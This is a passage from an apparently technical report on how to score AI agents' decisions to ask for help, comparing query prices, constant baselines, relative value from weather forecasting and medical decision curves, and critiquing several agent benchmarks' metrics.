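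Some evaluations leave out the queries an agent makes while learning. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, the source of the button example in the first section, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) trained agents in small grid worlds with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. In one version, the agent can ask to see its current reward for a charge of 0.2. Here too the best final policy never asks, but an agent that stops asking too early cannot learn which coin to collect. Parisi and colleagues paused learning at regular intervals to test the policy that the agent currently estimated to be best. The published return subtracts the charge only for queries made during these tests.

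The study's agent kept querying rewards after its policy was already optimal, and the charges did not affect its score. This scoring is reasonable for studying whether an agent can find the best policy at all. It would have a serious flaw as a metric that charges for queries, because an agent could ask at every step of training, never ask in the tests and incur no charge. A metric for learning agents has to add up the charges over the whole run.

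The metric also needs a realistic upper limit, because some rewards may be impossible to observe no matter how often the agent asks. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes the extreme case as hopeless, since if no reward is ever visible, any policy could be the best one and the agent can never find out which. Queries are worthless there, so never-ask is right whenever the metric charges for them. For cases where only some rewards stay hidden, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* defines the target as the policy that would be best if every hidden reward had its lowest possible value. Comparing agents with a policy that knows the hidden rewards would fault them for lacking information that no query could have provided.

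### Distance from the random mixture

Plotting error loss on the vertical axis against the number of queries on the horizontal axis makes it easier to separate how much an agent asks from how well it chooses its questions. Never-ask is at (0, 200) and always-ask is at (100, 0). The expected results of random mixtures of the two lie on the straight line between them. One decision in five needs help, so each random query prevents 2 points of loss on average, and Q queries leave an expected loss of 200 − 2Q.

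Only a policy with some information about individual decisions can be expected to fall below this line. The example agent has an error loss of 40 after 24 queries, which is 112 below the line's value of 152. A policy that asks one sure question is only 8 below the line, even though it ties for first on loss prevented per query.

In the notation of the cost formula, the agent asks on a share pH + (1 − p)F of its decisions. Substituting this share into the equation for the line and subtracting the agent's own error loss gives

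distance = N · L · p(1 − p) · (H − F).

For the example agent this is 100 · 10 · 0.16 · 0.7 = 112. The last factor is Peirce's index, so on a given set of decisions the distance ranks agents exactly as balanced accuracy does. It therefore has the same limitation. The cautious agent, 96 below the line, ranks behind the example agent even though its total cost is lower. The distance shows how well an agent tells decisions apart, but not whether it asks often enough, which depends on the query price.

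On the same plot, policies with equal total cost lie on lines that fall by c for each extra query. At c = 2, the two constant policies have the same total cost, so these lines are parallel to the random line, and the agent's distance from the random line equals its saving over either constant policy. At other values of c, an evaluator has to measure the saving against the better constant policy, as relative value does.

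The random line is straight only if answers do not carry over from one decision to another. The robot arm is a good example of what happens when they do. Muraleedharan and Anamika's method, SPARQ, asks for help when the arm's progress gets worse or stalls for a set number of steps, and then waits before it can ask again. They compared it with no oracle, random asking and asking at every step, after 50,000 steps of training:

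| Policy | Success rate | Queries per success | Return after charges, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 61% | 0.00 | 91.1 |
| Random asking | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always asking | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

Random asking made 47% as many queries as always asking. Linear interpolation between the two constant policies would predict a success rate of about 79% at that number of queries, but random asking succeeded every time. The arm learned enough from the corrections it received that it needed no more. If the evaluation had included only the two constant policies, SPARQ would have appeared to choose very well when to ask. But SPARQ made slightly more queries than random asking and had a slightly lower return, so it scores lower at this penalty per query and at any higher one.

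These differences are small and come from one simulated task. Muraleedharan and Anamika leave a study with several random seeds to future work. They suggest that random asking does well because the task is so simple that help is about equally useful at many moments. They think SPARQ's advantage is its low, steady rate of questions, which may be less tiring for a person, though the return does not measure this.

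They describe the arm with no oracle as a lower bound and the arm that always asks as an upper bound under unlimited supervision. These bounds apply to performance before query charges. After charges, always-ask can fall below never-ask, and a good policy can beat both. In the running case at c = 3, the total loss is 300 for always-ask, 200 for never-ask and 60 for perfect asking.

In the table above, always asking has the highest return even after charges, because the charge per query is so small. If the returns are averages per episode, the charges subtract only about 0.07 from a return of nearly 200, so the score is almost the same as reward alone. SPARQ would overtake always asking only if the charge per query rose to about 9.

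### Averaging over prices

A designer who doesn't know how much to penalize each query can score agents at several penalties and average the results. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, YRC-Bench, that does this. A novice agent controls a game character or a robot and can hand control to an expert at every step. The benchmark's constant policies are always-expert (always-ask) and always-novice (never-ask), and it also includes a policy that tosses a fair coin at each step.

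The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks. The novice has learned an easier or more familiar version of each and must then handle a harder or unfamiliar version. The expert is a program that has mastered the new version. The novice cannot practise with the expert beforehand, so it has to predict when it will need help.

Danesh and colleagues scale the price to the expert's performance. They run the expert alone on the test tasks and divide its average return by the average number of steps, which gives its average reward per step, R̄. The published formula for the reward at step t is

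r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄,

where α is a price between 0 and 1. As printed, this formula subtracts the charge at every step, whoever is in control. An agent would then gain nothing by asking less, except through any effect on the length of the episode. The accompanying explanation makes it clear that the charge is for querying the expert, so the second term should apply only on steps where the expert acts.

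With that correction, always-expert has a return of (1 − α)G, where G is the expert's average return without charges. At α = 0 it keeps the whole return, and at α = 1 it keeps nothing. Always-novice pays no charges and has the same return at every price. The score is the area under the curve of return against α. Over prices from 0 to 1, the area for always-expert is

∫ (1 − α)G dα = G/2,

and the area for always-novice is simply the novice's own return. Always-expert therefore wins if the novice earns less than half as much as the expert, and always-novice wins if it earns more.

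The published procedure uses six prices, from 1/6 to 1, and leaves out 0. Over this range, the area is 25/72 of G for always-expert and 5/6 of the novice's return for always-novice, so the threshold falls to 5/12, or about 0.42. If a novice earns 45% as much as the expert, always-expert wins over the full range but always-novice wins on the published grid. An evaluator can work out which policy wins in each environment from the expert's and novice's returns, before testing any method.

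The area may be less informative than it seems. As Danesh and colleagues define it, the policy that decides when to hand over control does not receive α as an input. If a policy behaves the same way at every α, its return falls linearly as α rises, and the area depends only on the return at the middle of the range. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 then gives the same result as setting α to 0.5, and averaging over the published grid gives the same result as setting it to about 0.58. The average would add information only if the agent knew α and could adapt to it.

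In the running case, suppose a correct decision earns 10 and a wrong one earns 0. The expert then earns 10 per decision, so α = 0.5 means a query price of 5. Never-ask scores 800, always-ask 500, the example agent 840 and perfect asking 900. The cautious agent, whose queries cost little at c = 1, scores 740, below never-ask. Nobody chose a query price of 5, but the range of prices has the same effect as choosing one.

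Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Some methods asked when the novice's confidence was low, and others when the situation looked unlike the novice's training. No method had the highest score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues were surprised that random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Its probability of asking was tuned on simulated test conditions and could be anything from 0 to 1, so it included always asking and never asking as special cases.

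Choosing when to hand over control improves scores in many of these environments, which is evidence against the reading that the tasks leave little room for judgment, as with the robot arm. As a reference, Danesh and colleagues trained policies directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which the other methods are not allowed to do. Using these policies as candidates brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. In one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest of these policies scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method.

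The more likely problem is that the novice's confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. In 15 of the 19 environments, the reference policies did better when they could see the environment than when they saw only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a novice trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful signals of its own uncertainty. The random baseline exposed this problem, because comparing the confidence-based methods only with each other would still have produced a winner.

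### Crediting a question with full information

Some evaluations never answer the agent's questions, so they have to estimate what an answer would have been worth. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions, scheduling meetings and summarising sales data. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The study tested five language models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools) and ran each combination three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and respects the constraints of the complete version, including any it was not told about.

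If an agent asks for clarification, nobody replies. To estimate what its questions might have achieved, Huang and colleagues use

estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F.

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. C is 1 if the agent asked at least one question about the task. F is the average success of the same model and harness on three runs of the complete version. If the agent asks a question, the run therefore receives F instead of J.

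An always-ask policy would receive that average every time. Across all models and harnesses it is 76.5%:

| What is unclear | Observed success | Estimate from the agents' own questions | Estimate if every run asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 76.5% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 76.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% | 76.5% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 76.5% |
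| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 76.5% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 76.5% |

On average over the six versions, the agents' own questions raise success from 19.7% to 28.6%, while always asking would raise it by nearly 57 points. An agent that asked only when it was going to fail could do slightly better, since it would keep all its unaided successes. But the estimate does not penalize questions, and it excludes the complete versions, where questions would be unnecessary. Always-ask would beat the agents in the study unless the metric deducted more than half the value of a successful task for each run with a question.

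The estimate also doesn't depend on what the agent asks or when. A run counts as asking even if the agent goes straight on with the task, and any violation before the question is ignored. When the constraints are missing, an agent could open a forbidden file, finish the task, then ask whether it had permission, and still receive the full-information average. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a complete answer and leave out earlier violations and the burden of the interaction. They present the estimate as a measure of what clarification could recover, separate from the observed results.

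The estimate reverses one comparison between systems. The observed success rate of the NullClaw harness is 2.3 points below that of the Codex harness, but its estimated rate is 6.4 points above. NullClaw asks in 26.6% of runs, while the other three harnesses ask in 8.5% to 10.7%. A run chosen at random gains about 55 points by asking, so the difference in asking rates alone would give NullClaw roughly 9 or 10 points. Its actual gain relative to Codex is 8.7 points. NullClaw's lead in the estimate could therefore come entirely from asking more often, without any skill in choosing when to ask.

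## Choosing the query price and the baseline to beat

The example agent beats both constant policies at a query price of 1 but loses to always-ask at a price of 0.05, even though it behaves identically in both cases. A designer who wants the score to reflect judgment has to pick a price at which judgment can make a difference, then compare the agent with the stronger constant policy at that price.

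### The price at which the constant policies tie

Over N decisions, always-ask costs Nc and never-ask costs NpL. The two costs are equal when

c = pL.

In the running case, the tie price is 0.2 × 10 = 2, at which both policies cost 200. Always-ask costs less below that price, and never-ask costs less above it.

Choosing questions well helps an agent most at the tie price, c = 2. Perfect asking saves 16 over the better constant policy at c = 0.2, 80 at c = 1, 160 at c = 2, 80 at c = 6 and 20 at c = 9. Near either end of the price range, the better constant policy does almost as well as perfect asking.

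If the real price is known, a designer can keep it and change the mix of tasks. With c = 1 and L = 10, the always-ask and never-ask policies tie when one decision in ten needs help. The altered mix tests only how well an agent distinguishes decisions that need help from those that don't. If one decision in five needs help in actual use, the altered mix will give a wrong estimate of the agent's score there.

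### Relative value

Relative value measures how much of the possible saving an agent achieves:

V = (cost of the better constant policy − cost of the agent) / (cost of the better constant policy − cost of perfect asking).

Perfect asking has a relative value of 1, and the better constant policy has a relative value of 0. The table includes the cautious agent from the earlier sections, which asks 52 questions and makes no errors.

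| Query price | Always-ask | Never-ask | Perfect asking | Example agent | Relative value, example agent | Relative value, cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 200 | 4 | 44.8 | −1.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 64 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 600 | 200 | 120 | 184 | 0.20 | −1.40 |

At c = 0.2 the example agent has a negative relative value because it does worse than always-ask. It saves 15.2 in query charges by not asking on 76 decisions, but its four errors on those decisions add 40 in penalties. By the break-even rule, a question at this price is worth asking when the chance of error exceeds 2%, and the agent's error rate on those decisions is 5.3%.

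The same reasoning gives the full range of prices at which the agent beats both constant policies. It beats always-ask if c/L is above 5.3%, and never-ask if c/L is below 66.7%, the share of its questions that were needed (16 of 24). So its relative value is positive between c = 0.53 and c = 6.67. A negative value outside this range means that the agent asks too rarely or too often for the price, not that it can't tell decisions apart.

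Relative value is also less stable when there is little to save. If the example agent missed one more needed question, its relative value would fall by 0.05 at c = 2 but by 0.61 at c = 0.2. A small test set can therefore produce very high or very low values at extreme prices.

### Why relative value equals H − F at the tie

At c = pL, each constant policy costs pL per decision. Putting c = pL into the cost formula from the first section gives the agent's cost per decision as

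pL · [1 − (1 − p)(H − F)].

The agent therefore saves pL(1 − p)(H − F). Perfect asking has H = 1 and F = 0, so it saves pL(1 − p). The ratio of the first saving to the second is H − F, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the example agent. H − F is Peirce's index, so the ranking at the tie price is the same as under balanced accuracy.

At other prices, the cost formula gives

V = 1 − F − (1 − H) · p(L − c) / ((1 − p)c) when c is below pL, and

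V = H − F · (1 − p)c / (p(L − c)) when c is above pL.

Both fractions equal 1 at the tie. The first grows as the price falls below the tie, which makes missed questions count for more, and the second grows as the price rises above it, which makes needless questions count for more. An agent's relative value therefore can't be higher at another price than at the tie.

### Weather forecasts and biopsies

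Relative value comes from weather forecasting. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) used it to assess probability forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The underlying cost-loss model dates from the early twentieth century. A road authority can grit the roads at a cost C, or do nothing and risk a loss L from accidents and delays if ice forms. Without a forecast, its best plan is to grit every night or never. Gritting corresponds to asking, and the frequency of ice to the need rate.

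Forecasts with skill can still be useless to some users. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson looks at five-day forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio C/L of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would give them. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing, because always protecting themselves or never doing so served them at least as well.

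Medicine has a close equivalent in decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed as a way to judge prediction models by the consequences of using them. Their starting point is the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment. This threshold t plays the role of c/L, and it determines how many needless treatments are worth one necessary one. In this report's notation, the net benefit of a model is

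pH − (1 − p)F · t/(1 − t).

Net benefit is the saving over never-ask per decision, divided by L − c. "Treat none" always has a net benefit of 0. Researchers plot "treat none" and "treat all" as reference lines alongside the model.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a made-up study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One man in ten has the aggressive kind, and a further test detects 40% of those cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, "treat all" and "treat none" both have a net benefit of 0, while the test has a net benefit of 0.03. A perfect test would have a net benefit of 0.10, so the relative value is 0.3, which is again H − F. For a patient who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk, the net benefit is 0.035 with the test and 0.053 with a biopsy for everyone,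 so that patient should skip the test and have the biopsy.

Vickers and colleagues cite a real example, a prostate biopsy model that had a lower net benefit than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk because it underestimated the risk of cancer. They also point out that dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten would not change its ranking of patients, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and might decide against a biopsy. Similarly, an overconfident agent may correctly identify its riskiest decisions but still ask about too few of them.

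### Who sets the price

The tie price treats the constant policies equally, which helps a designer compare how well agents tell decisions apart, but it matches the real cost of a question only by coincidence. At c = 2 the example agent beats the cautious agent, and at c = 1 the order reverses. If the score will be used to choose an agent, the price should come from the people who will answer the questions and be affected by the errors.

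Doctors have a practical way to find this number. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Similarly, a supervisor could say how many questions they would accept to prevent one error of a given kind. If the answer is ten, then c = L/10, which is 1 in the running case. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* describes such figures as fairly easy to obtain by asking about common medical practice. They are probably harder to obtain for AI agents, since few people have years of practice supervising them.

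Evaluators should also fix the price before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the developer of the example agent could choose c = 2, the developer of the cautious agent could choose c = 1, and each agent would win at its own developer's price. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold before the analysis, after talking to clinical experts and patient groups. It adds that they may need a range of thresholds, because a single one is unlikely to suit every clinic and every patient.

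A range is useful only if it covers prices someone might plausibly face. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate curve at a threshold of 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The cost-loss ratios that Richardson collects from studies of real decisions are also low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

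Averaging over every ratio from 0 to 1 can hide a system's value to the people who would use it. The Brier skill score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, equals the overall value to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly over that range. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the score was only 0.06, although the users who stood to benefit most could get about 60% of the possible saving. Richardson therefore recommends reporting several measures.

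The cautious agent scored below never-ask in the previous section for the same reason, since most of the prices in the average were far above the ones it suits. YRC-Bench scales its prices to the expert's average reward, so it has this weakness too unless that scale happens to match what the expert's time is worth.

### Whether to tell the agent

If nobody tells the agent the price, the score depends partly on whether the agent guesses it. The effect can be large. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, Richardson considers forecasts of unusually warm weather and a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. If this user acts whenever the forecast probability is at least 10%, the user gets 40% of the possible saving, but waiting until the probability is above 50% yields none of it from the same forecasts.

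An evaluation of judgment should therefore state the query price and the cost of an error in the agent's instructions, and repeat the tasks at several prices. An agent that behaved like the cautious agent at low prices and the example agent at high ones would have a relative value of 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20 at the four prices in the table. Neither agent does that well across all four prices with its fixed policy. Stating the price may not be enough, because You et al. found that models kept consulting an expert at a price that made it pointless. The evaluation should detect this failure.

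An evaluator can reasonably withhold the query price from the agent, because users rarely say how much an interruption bothers them and a designer may want to know how the agent behaves by default. The score then measures how well the agent's default behavior suits users who mind interruptions as much as that price assumes. A low score is therefore not evidence of poor judgment.

When an agent produces a probability of error, the evaluator could also pick the best threshold for asking at each price after seeing the results. Forecast verification guidance from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls the value obtained this way "potential value". A user has to choose a threshold from past performance and apply it to new cases, so the actual value may be lower if conditions change or the past sample was small. To estimate an agent's actual value, the evaluator would choose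 thresholds on one set of tasks and score the agent on another.

### When nobody knows the price

An evaluator who can't find out the price can still publish the costs over a plausible range and mark where the ranking changes. In the running case, the cautious agent has the lowest cost up to c = 1.43, the example agent from there to c = 6.67, and never-ask above that. The cautious agent asks 28 more questions than the example agent and makes 4 fewer errors, which is seven extra questions per error prevented. It is the better choice for a user who would accept more than seven, and users can decide that much more easily than they can set an exact price.

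If one agent is best at every plausible query price, the exact price doesn't affect the choice of agent. If the best agent depends on the price, Vickers and colleagues would usually call the benefit unproven, or limited to settings with particular preferences. Some medical researchers already report their results this cautiously. In *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status*, the model generally beat "treat all" but had only a limited advantage over "treat none" at several thresholds, and the paper states that clinical usefulness has not been established.

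Sometimes nobody can give even a rough range for the query price. Vickers and colleagues argue that a prediction model is then useless for making decisions, since a predicted risk of 40% can't guide a choice if no one knows whether 40% is high. An agent likewise has no basis for deciding when to ask. The evaluator can still publish the numbers of errors and questions, but combining them into a single score would mean choosing a price without saying so.

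### When always asking is right

Everything so far assumes that an error has a fixed, moderate cost. If L rises to 1,000 while a question still costs 1, always-ask costs 100 and the example agent costs 4,024. The tie price would rise to 200, and a designer who used it would charge 200 for a question that costs 1, just to keep always-ask from winning. A good metric would rank always-ask above the example agent here, because always-ask is the better policy at these costs.

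*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which a single mistake may be irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows it the action the mentor would take. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes a payoff, so it can learn only from the mentor.

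They also assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe for one input, its loss of safety on another input is at most proportional to the distance between the two. This gives the agent a way to apply an answer to a situation it hasn't asked about.

If the share of steps on which an agent queries falls towards zero as the number of steps T grows, its worst-case expected regret provably approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

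The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. An agent that makes far fewer queries than there are sections has to guess in most of them. Local generalization keeps the risk from each wrong guess tiny, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and a proportionality constant of 1, an agent that has queried in 1,000 sections guesses wrong on about 45% of steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess. Its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

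Always-ask has zero regret in this setting because it does whatever the mentor would do. The theorem doesn't require a query at every step, but it does rule out an agent that gradually stops needing help. It also sets no price on a query, so it doesn't show when asking would take too much of the mentor's time. And the guarantee is only as good as the mentor, since an agent that matches a mentor who eventually causes a disaster will cause one too.

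If the mentor's behaviour is learnable, however, regret and query rate can both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this when the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class has finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. The VC case also requires that inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights by querying the mentor at random moments. Otherwise it follows one of the candidates, unless the current input is far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action that the candidate proposes, in which case it asks the mentor.

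The query rate can approach zero very slowly, though. If each input consists of n numbers, the bound on the number of queries over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps this allows queries on 10% of steps when n = 1 and on 72% when n = 10. These are upper limits, and a better algorithm might need far fewer queries. But the theory gives no reason to mark an agent down for asking most of the time in a complex and dangerous environment. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can become self-sufficient while also earning high rewards in a world with irreversible actions.

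A metric should therefore score tasks where an error could be catastrophic separately from the rest. On those tasks, always-ask is the baseline to match, and an agent should get credit for asking less only if it is just as safe.

### The agent's own unaided run is a poor baseline

Many evaluations compare an agent that can ask with the same agent when it can't, and report the improvement. This baseline, the agent's own never-ask policy, can make a weak agent look better than a strong one, because an agent that does worse without asking has more room to improve.

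Suppose a weaker agent would get 50 of the 100 decisions wrong without help. It is exactly as good as the example agent at choosing when to ask, with the same hit rate and false-ask rate. A third, stronger agent gets only 4 decisions wrong and never asks. At c = 1 they compare as follows:

| Agent | Unaided errors | Questions | Remaining errors | Total cost | Gain over own unaided run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
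| Weaker agent | 50 | 45 | 10 | 145 | 355 |
| Example agent | 20 | 24 | 4 | 64 | 136 |
| Stronger agent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 |

Ranking the agents by gain gives the opposite order from ranking them by total cost. Using percentage gains doesn't help much, because the weaker agent still ranks higher, cutting its unaided cost by 71% compared with 68% for the example agent. Yet the weaker agent's total cost is higher than that of always-ask, which is 100 regardless of the agent's ability.

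Published results show how much the starting point matters when comparing gains. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from agents' tasks, supplied it at chosen points during the run, and measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, early clarification of the goal raised this chance from 0.40 to 0.78. Early clarification of missing background knowledge raised it from 0.60 to 0.80, though this result rests on only five combinations of task and model. The first gain is nearly twice the second, but the final results are almost equal. Comparing gains suits the paper's purpose of finding out when each kind of information is most useful, but it would be a poor way to rank agents.

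Relative value divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which creates a different problem when the success rates with full information from the start and with none of the missing information are close together. On MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing constraint, both rates were 0.12, so the ratio is undefined. On one set of coding tasks, agents did better without the information (0.75) than with it (0.67), which Gulati and colleagues attribute to sampling variability. Early clarification improved the rate to 0.92 on those tasks, but its relative value would be about −2.

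The unaided run can also misrepresent what the agent would do alone. Gulati and colleagues switched off the tool for asking questions in these runs, and warn that agents may plan differently when they know they can't ask. A developer could also lower the baseline, deliberately or not, by always giving the agent an oracle during training, so that it never learns to manage without one.

Using the same reference policies for every agent fixes this. If the oracle is reliable, always-ask is easy to hold fixed because its cost depends only on the price and the number of decisions. For never-ask and perfect asking, the evaluator can choose one reference model, publish its unaided errors and leave it unchanged. With the example agent's unaided errors as the reference, the better constant policy costs 100 and perfect asking costs 20. The weaker agent then scores −0.56, the example agent 0.45 and the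 stronger agent 0.75, so agents with lower total costs score higher. An agent can score above 1 if it needs less help than the reference model.

The raw total cost, the number of questions and the number of errors should appear beside the ratio. They show whether a good score comes from asking well or from rarely needing to ask, and they let a reader who would set a different query price redo the calculation.

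## Batching, splitting and repeating questions

So far, each question has concerned one decision. But an agent built on a language model writes its own messages, so it can ask about one decision or a hundred at once. If the score charges for each message, the agent can reduce its charge by combining questions into fewer messages, without choosing better questions.

If the charge of 1 in the running case applies to each message, always-ask can put all 100 questions in one message, for a total charge of 1 and no errors. Perfect asking is charged 20 if it sends its questions one at a time. The table also shows a two-part charge of 1 per message plus 0.9 per item, where an item is one decision that the message asks about.

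| Policy | Sent singly, 1 per message | One message, 1 per message | One message, 1 plus 0.9 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-ask | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Always-ask | 100 | 1 | 91 |
| Example agent | 64 | 41 | 62.6 |
| Cautious agent | 52 | 1 | 47.8 |
| Perfect asking | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Changing the charge per message doesn't help, because the example agent does worse than always-ask at every charge. If each message adds k to the penalty, always-ask's total is k and the agent's is k + 40, since the agent still makes four errors.

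With a further charge of d per item, the total is k + 100d for always-ask and k + 24d + 40 for the example agent. Both totals include the message charge k, so the agent does better if d is above 0.53, the same threshold as in the previous section. The message charge affects only how an agent groups its questions, so the item charge is needed to make it selective about which ones to ask.

Adding the item charge raises the total charge for a question sent alone to 1.9, so a designer should check whether that is appropriate. If the actual burden of a lone question is 1, charges of 0.1 per message and 0.9 per item would fit better. Always-ask in one message would then be charged 90.1 and the example agent 61.7.

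The designer also has to define an item. "Please give me the right answer for every decision" is grammatically a single request. If it counts as one item, the charge for always-ask is again almost zero, so the evaluator should count the decisions an answer settles rather than the sentences in the question. Needless answers have to count too, or the charge for asking about everything would be no higher than the charge for asking only where help is needed.

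### When batching saves a person's time

A low charge for a batch can be correct. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), whose *LHAW* project removes information from long agent tasks, point out that each clarification can interrupt the work, delay it and make the supervisor switch attention. Much of that disruption comes with the first question in a message, and a second question adds little. Under the two-part charge of 1 per message and 0.9 per question, the example agent is charged 45.6 for 24 separate questions and 22.6 for the same questions in one message. If the supervisor can handle only one or two interruptions a day, the metric should reward batching.

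The saving depends on the agent knowing all its questions at once and on no answer making another question unnecessary. Suppose again that a single correction prevents all 20 errors. An agent that asks at each decision until it receives the correction needs about 4.8 questions on average, for a total charge of 9.1 at 1.9 each. Always-ask is charged 91 for its single message, mostly for answers that the first correction would have made redundant.

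### How HiL-Bench scores questions

HiL-Bench tries to measure how well agents choose their questions, but it sets no penalty per question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, used 150 software repair tasks and 150 tasks that require an SQL database query. In each task, annotators hid three to five pieces of necessary information, called blockers, for a total of 1,131.

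About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as the maximum length of a "quick pit stop" in a question about motor racing. Ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", make up 36%, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones. Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or work out from the files. A task was included only if the reference models failed it at least 95% of the time without help.

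The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. A fixed language model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The model has a precision of 97% and a recall of 91% against human labels, so it rejects about one valid question in eleven. Trinh and colleagues aimed for higher precision than recall because they considered rejecting valid questions the more damaging mistake. But rejecting valid questions lowers recall, so their reasoning supports prioritizing recall instead.

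The main score is Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the formula with an agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

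If each relevant question resolves a new blocker, the formula simplifies. With b blockers resolved out of B, using n questions, precision is b/n and recall is b/B, so

Ask-F1 = 2b / (n + B).

Never-ask resolves no blockers and scores 0. These tasks have no fixed list of decisions, so the score of always-ask depends on how many things there are to ask about. On a task with the average 3.8 blockers, an agent with a 13-question checklist that covered all of them would score 0.45, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. Writing such a short checklist would take some knowledge of the task, and a much longer one would score badly.

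Batching questions doesn't work either, because the judge matches a compound question to at most one blocker, the one it targets most directly, and treats very broad questions as irrelevant. An agent that puts all its questions into one message can therefore get at most one answer.

An agent can still get a substantial Ask-F1 score with only one answer per task. If it asked exactly one question per task, always about a real blocker, its precision would be 100% and its recall would be 300/1,131, or 27%. Its Ask-F1 would be 42%, but it would pass almost no tasks because at least two blockers would remain in each. The table lists this policy with the published results. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in three attempts.

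| Model or policy | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| One sure question per task | 100% | 27% | 42% | near 0 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% | 21% |
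| GPT-5.3-codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 19% | 28% | 23% | 8% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 41% | 12% | 19% | 7% |
| Never-ask | undefined | 0 | 0 | near 0 |

Ranking the ten models by recall gives the same order as ranking them by pass@3, except for a few swapped neighbours. Precision has little effect on pass@3, because a needless question does not stop an agent from solving the task. An agent with a complete checklist would therefore score very well on pass@3, however long the checklist was.

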